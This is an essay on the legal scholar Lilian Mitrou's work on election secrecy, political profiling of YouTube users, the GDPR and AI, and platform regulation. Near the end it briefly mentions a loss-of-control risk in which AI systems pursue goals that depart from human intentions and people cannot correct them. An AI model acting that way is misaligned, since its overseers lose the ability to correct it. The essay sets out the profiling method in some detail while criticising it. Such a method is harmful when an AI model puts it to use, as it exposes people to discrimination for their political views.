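Engineers cannot build a "proportionate" or "democratic" system from legal argument alone, because they need to know what the system must and must not do. In papers on internet voting written in 2002 and 2003 with Dimitris Gritzalis and other computer security specialists, Mitrou examined the technical implications of constitutional rules on elections.

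The secret ballot, which the Greek constitution requires for parliamentary elections, is an example. At a polling station, an official checks the voter's name, and the voter then drops an unmarked envelope into a box. This procedure keeps the name and the vote apart without anyone having to think about it. If people voted online, one server could receive both.

The engineers' first requirement is therefore that the system confirm a voter's right to vote and block a second vote without letting anyone, including the people who run the system, link the ballot to the voter. One solution is to encrypt each vote, detach the name, and have several independent bodies shuffle the ballots before anyone decrypts them.

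Secrecy also protects voters from bribes and threats. The system must not give voters a receipt that proves how they voted, because a buyer could demand to see it, though no software can stop a relative from watching the screen at home. Voters also want to check that the system counted their vote correctly. A receipt would be the simplest way to do this, so designers have to find another.

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised a further difficulty when it ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 federal election. It did so because ordinary citizens could not check the essential steps of the count without technical knowledge. A system can protect secrecy perfectly and still fail this test, and the cryptography that protects secrecy tends to make the test harder to pass.

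### Profiling YouTube users

In 2013 Mitrou helped build the sort of tool she had warned about. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kandias, Mitrou, Vasilis Stavrou and Dimitris Gritzalis tried to work out the political views of Greek YouTube users from what they posted and watched. All four signed the paper as members of a security laboratory at the Athens University of Economics and Business.

They started with a few Greek users and followed their subscriptions and comments to other users, collecting only public data. This gave them 12,964 users, 207,377 videos and 2,043,362 comments from 2005 to 2012. They replaced the usernames with codes, but admitted that someone could undo this by typing a comment into a search engine.

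A sociologist then sorted sample comments into three groups. "Radical" meant anything from the centre-left to the far left, "conservative" anything from the centre-right to the far right, and "neutral" everything else. For each group, the sample contained 300 comments in Greek script and 300 in "greeklish", Greek written in Latin letters. The researchers trained three standard classification programs on these comments and kept the one that performed best.

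The program could not analyze the videos themselves, so it classified each one by its comments. Neutral comments did not count. Each political comment scored 1, plus its share of all the likes on the video's comments, minus its share of all the dislikes. A comment with 90 of 150 likes and 10 of 40 dislikes scored 1 + 0.6 − 0.25 = 1.35. The program then labeled the video with the side that had the higher total.

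Users got their labels in a similar way. Their own comments counted for 3, their uploads and favourites for 2 each, and their playlists for 1. Someone with radical comments and favourites, neutral uploads and conservative playlists would score 5 to 1 and be labelled radical.

The program classified 87% of test comments correctly. Kandias and colleagues point out that this figure is high partly because most comments were neutral and easy to recognise. The program was right 77% of the time when it labelled a comment conservative and 83% of the time when it labelled one radical.

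The study gives no accuracy figure for its labelling of users, the result that would matter to an employer or the police. It labelled about half of them, although only 2% of all comments were political. One political video in a playlist could be enough to label a user, and the video's own label depended on strangers' comments. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and said that further training could improve them. The study therefore shows that political profiling was feasible and took few resources in 2013, but not that it was reliable. Unreliable profiling can also do serious harm, because people seldom learn that they have been labelled and so can't correct the label.

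The researchers called their program a "horror story" and a "Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They warned that employers could discriminate against people with unpopular views, and that users who feared this would censor themselves. They added that such a tool could endanger lives under an authoritarian government. The program exposed even users with private profiles, because it could collect their comments on other people's videos.

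Mitrou and her co-authors justified the work as a way to raise awareness. People underestimate how widely their posts spread, and a working example is more convincing than a warning. Security researchers often give a similar reason for publishing an attack, which is that others can then defend against it. But a company can repair a software flaw, whereas YouTube users could do little except change their privacy settings or stop commenting. The paper also explains the method in enough detail for others to copy it.

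The Data Protection Directive generally prohibited processing data that reveal political opinions, with an exception for data that people had "manifestly made public". Kandias and colleagues discuss how this exception could apply to comments posted under a real name. But many YouTube users wrote under pseudonyms, and publishing a comment about a song does not make public the political label that a program later derives from it.

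The awareness argument doesn't fit a companion study from the same year. In *Can we trust this user?*, Kandias, Stavrou and colleagues (2013), again including Mitrou, used the same YouTube data to find people with a negative attitude to the police and other authorities. Their program classified 81% of comments correctly and flagged 37% of users. This time the researchers proposed using it to identify employees who might turn against their organisation.

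They argue that employers should use the method only for sensitive posts in critical infrastructure, such as security officers. They suggest checking only shortlisted candidates, asking for explicit consent, or having a trusted third party order the check. Under their "democracy test", a method that works may still be unacceptable because it damages the essence of a fundamental right.

Consent is the weakest of these safeguards. A candidate who refuses the check will probably not get the job, and the study acknowledges the unequal power between employers and staff. In 2019, the HDPA fined the Greek business of the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly for relying on its employees' consent to process their data.

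## What does she say about artificial intelligence and the law?

Mitrou thinks the GDPR already governs most uses of artificial intelligence that involve personal data, and that its general rules can adapt to new systems. She argued this in *Data Protection, Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Services* (2019), a study of about 90 pages on whether the GDPR is "artificial intelligence-proof".

Microsoft commissioned the study in 2018. According to a note at the start, the views are Mitrou's own and not necessarily the company's. Microsoft sells "cognitive services", which are ready-made AI functions, such as speech or face recognition, that developers build into their own products. It therefore had an interest in the study's conclusion, because a finding that existing law was enough would weaken the case for new rules. Mitrou was also judging a law whose negotiations she had chaired in 2014.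 Still, she is not especially gentle with the industry. She uses Microsoft's use of customers' data to improve its products as her example of how AI systems extract more and more data about their users.

She had asked a similar question in a 2017 book chapter, *The General Data Protection Regulation: A Law for the Digital Age?* The study cites it for the point that, as computers improve, data can reveal far more than they did when someone agreed to share them. According to the University of the Aegean, she and A. Vorras published a Greek article on AI and the GDPR in 2018.

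In the study, Mitrou did not expect "general AI", a system that can learn and act like a person across every kind of task, in the coming decades. Norway's data protection authority, which she cites, thought the same. This was a common view in early 2019, but progress since then has been much faster than expected. Her legal argument doesn't depend on that prediction, because she was writing about the narrow systems already in use.

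### Why the GDPR covers AI

The GDPR does not mention AI. Mitrou sees this as a deliberate choice to regulate the effects of data processing on people, whatever the technique. Under the law, information is personal if someone could use it to single out an individual, even without a name. A voice recording or a prediction about someone's future health can therefore be personal data. The test also includes future identification, so a company that plans to keep data for ten years should consider whether anyone could identify the people concerned in the ninth year.

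"Processing" is just as broad and includes everything from collecting data to erasing them. The GDPR therefore applies when a developer trains a model on personal data, and again when a bank uses the model to assess a customer. It does not apply to truly anonymous data or to someone who uses an AI app for purely private purposes, but it still binds the app's provider.

Mitrou admits that courts and authorities may interpret broad wording in different ways, leaving companies unsure of their duties. She still prefers broad wording to frequent amendments, because the technology would change again while legislators were negotiating. Mobile apps, for example, spread rapidly between the Commission's proposal for the GDPR and its adoption.

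### Where AI strains the rules

Machine learning often gets value from data by using them for purposes nobody had planned, which conflicts with purpose limitation. In one of Mitrou's examples, a company that records people's commands to a voice assistant may not analyse the recordings for biometric traits. Whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose depends partly on what people would reasonably expect and how the new use would affect them. Scientific research has more freedom, but many models go on learning after release, so it is hard to tell research from ordinary use.

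AI conflicts more directly with data minimisation, the rule that organisations may use only the data they need. Developers tend to assume that more data will give better results. Mitrou cites a survey of British, French and German businesses in which 72% said they had gathered data they never used. Norway's data protection authority suggested that developers start with a small amount of training data and check the model's accuracy as they add more. Mitrou thinks the rule may require an organisation to do without AI if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim.

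Transparency rules require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but this is difficult. The French authority, the CNIL, warned that even designers were losing the ability to understand their systems' results. Mitrou prefers describing plainly how a system reaches its decisions to publishing its code, which few people could read.

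She doubts that consent can solve these problems. People can't meaningfully agree to uses that the company does not foresee. They may also withdraw their consent after a model has learned from their data, and the developer may then have to retrain it. She expected companies to turn instead to "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own interests against people's rights.

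### Impact assessments and design

Mitrou relies on two parts of the GDPR to keep the law up to date. One is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which an organisation must carry out before starting high-risk processing. The organisation describes the processing and its purpose, considers whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out measures to address them. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing.

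Mitrou thinks most machine learning applications will probably need an assessment. It should cover discrimination as well as privacy, because a recruitment program trained on records in which most software developers are men may learn to favour men. Where appropriate, the organisation must also ask the people affected for their views. She acknowledges that forecasting is hard and that a technology's consequences often become clear only long after its release, so the organisation has to update the assessment as the system changes.

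The other tool is data protection by design. Article 25 requires a controller to apply it when choosing how a system will work, and to maintain the safeguards while the system runs. A clinic that wants to predict missed appointments could, for instance, give its model only age bands and attendance records, and no medical files.

Both tools leave the first judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system. That organisation can easily treat an assessment as a form to fill in after it has already decided, and a regulator with few staff will seldom notice.

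### The refused online loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan on a bank's website and a program rejects the application. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant contest the refusal and have a person reconsider it.

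Mitrou calls the right in Article 22 "quite narrow". It applies only if no human takes a real part in the decision. To take a real part, an employee must assess the data independently and have the authority to depart from the program's recommendation, not merely confirm it. In her reading, the right also does not cover preparatory work, such as setting the criteria for a profile.

The Court of Justice took a wider view in December 2023 in *SCHUFA*. A bank in Germany had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score.

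The ruling conflicts only partly with Mitrou's reading. Unlike a score, general criteria for a profile do not concern a particular applicant, and the Court did not decide that setting them falls under Article 22.

When Mitrou wrote, scholars disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions one in Recital 71, part of its introductory text, but recitals are not binding and Article 22 does not mention it. Several scholars had concluded in 2017 that no such right existed. Mitrou treated it as a real right, a specific form of the right to information. She added that a company need not open the "black box" of the algorithm, as long as the person can understand the reasons for the decision. The company could, for example, disclose which variables the model used, how good the data were and how large the margin of error was.

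The Court largely agreed with her in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15, which gives people access to their data, so it did not have to rely on the recital. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

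### The AI Act and the plan to amend the GDPR

The EU nevertheless decided it needed another law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, and puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Many of these duties apply even if a system uses no personal data. They also fall on makers the GDPR may not reach. For example, a firm that sells a bank a faulty scoring program may never handle customers' data, so under the GDPR only the bank would be responsible.

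Mitrou had claimed only that the GDPR could deal with AI when it processes personal data, and that claim has held up better. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted without needing a change in the law that legitimate interests could justify training an AI model under certain conditions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes anyway, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR would state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data and loosen Article 22, so that a company could automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission argued that companies needed legal certainty, and Mitrou had admitted in 2019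 that uncertainty was a weakness.

Mitrou coordinated a response to some of these proposals in *Πώς μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* ("How can artificial intelligence be ethical and lawful?"), a study published by the Greek think tank diaNEOsis in July 2026. She worked with 14 contributors, including the law professor Vagelis Papakonstantinou. The title pages describe her as vice-president of the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics. The study's general positions are the team's, so they are weaker evidence of her own views than the 2019 text.

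The team understands why the EU wants to strengthen its economy, but warns that growth without rules may be fragile and short-lived. It is surprised that the Commission wants to drop the AI Act's direct duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI. Under the proposal, the Commission and national governments would only have to "encourage" companies to do this. The team also stresses that the Act will depend on independent and effective national supervisors, the subject of Mitrou's doctorate 33 years earlier.

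The diaNEOsis team holds that codes of ethical principles can give early warning of problems but cannot replace legislation, because they are too general, they bind no one, and no parliament has voted on them. The philosopher Stavroula Tsinorema adds in her contribution that ethics helps people choose well among the choices the law permits. For example, a company could lawfully use AI to answer a bereavement helpline and still have good reasons not to.

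The team also mentions warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It lists loss of control as a risk, in which systems pursue goals that depart from human intentions and people may be unable to correct them. But the summary is mostly about present legal problems. Near the end, the team turns from controlling a more intelligent machine to whether society can control the mostly private companies that hold technological power. The summary does not predict an AI takeover or discuss technical methods of alignment.

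### Algorithms in government

In the title of her Greek book on algorithms, listed on Goodreads, Mitrou asks whether an algorithm can be ethical, just and transparent, and whether it can judge and govern. She had already addressed the question about governing in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, a 2021 conference paper with Marijn Janssen and Euripidis Loukis.

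The abstract on the University of the Aegean's site distinguishes three degrees of automation. A system may decide by itself, decide with a human "in the loop", or only recommend a decision that an official is free to reject. Mitrou and her co-authors examine how much human control the law requires, using four sets of requirements: the rule of law, fairness and non-discrimination, justification and accountability, and legal certainty.

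These requirements can conflict. An official with discretion can consider a family's unusual circumstances when deciding on a benefit, but may also treat two similar families differently. A program is likely to be more consistent, but may miss the circumstance that should have changed the result. The three authors conclude that humans always remain accountable, and so must have enough authority to control the system and deal with bad outcomes.

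The diaNEOsis team is more doubtful about systems that only recommend. Officials often follow a computer's suggestion without checking it, which is known as "automation bias". An overworked official who has to give reasons only when rejecting the program's suggestion will probably accept it. Human oversight can then become a pretence, even though a person signs each decision.

As a first step, the team wants public bodies to tell people when they use an AI system. It doubts that this alone would make the decision understandable, but a citizen who isn't told would not know there was an automated decision to challenge. Greek administrative law also requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions, which is hard if the official cannot explain the system's recommendation. Civil servants who use chatbots add further risks, including invented facts, leaks of confidential data and a gradual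 loss of their own skills.

### Platforms, children and elections

Mitrou's most recent published statements are about social media. In an interview of 6 November, WIRED Greece's *Πώς τα bots και τα deepfakes διαβρώνουν τη δημοκρατία* (2026), she says that the existence of false content matters less than what the platform's algorithm promotes. Recommendation systems build a profile of each user and show material that fits it, and the user's reactions then reinforce the profile. She says that after she wrote about Iran, she began to see advertisements for Muslim clothing because the system had detected the word "Iran".

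The 2013 YouTube study dealt with building such profiles. In the interview, she is concerned with how platforms then use them to decide what people see. She calls endless scrolling a typical case of "addictive design", meaning features that keep people using a service longer than they intended. She thinks the EU still has a lot of work to do to combat it, especially with the largest platforms.

She also supports barring minors from social media, and compares the ban to the age limit for driving. A parent may trust a 15-year-old with the car, but the law rightly refuses the child a licence. The comparison leaves out a difficulty that a data protection lawyer would normally raise, which is that a platform has to check everyone's age to keep children out. Adults may therefore also have to show a document or let software estimate their age from their face. In the published interview, she does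 not discuss how platforms should check ages.

Mitrou tells WIRED Greece that fake accounts "create a climate" in elections by making an opinion look more popular than it is. She recalls the public consultation on Greece's 2010 citizenship law, which she had helped to draft. About 9,000 of the roughly 10,000 comments were identical, and she believes they came from the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn. Officials could easily spot the copying then, but today's methods are more sophisticated, and a language model can write 9,000 different comments with the same message.

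Her main recent example is Romania, where the constitutional court in December 2024 annulled the first round of the presidential election after a campaign on TikTok. She says fake accounts created the climate there and the recommendation system made the content visible. The court also cited undeclared campaign spending. Nobody has established how many votes the online campaign changed.

Mitrou points out that authorities can ask platforms for activity records to find out whether an account belongs to a real person. This doesn't necessarily conflict with her defence of anonymity and her criticism of data retention, because a request about particular suspicious accounts is much narrower than storing everyone's records. But it could still expose a real critic who had good reasons to use a false name.
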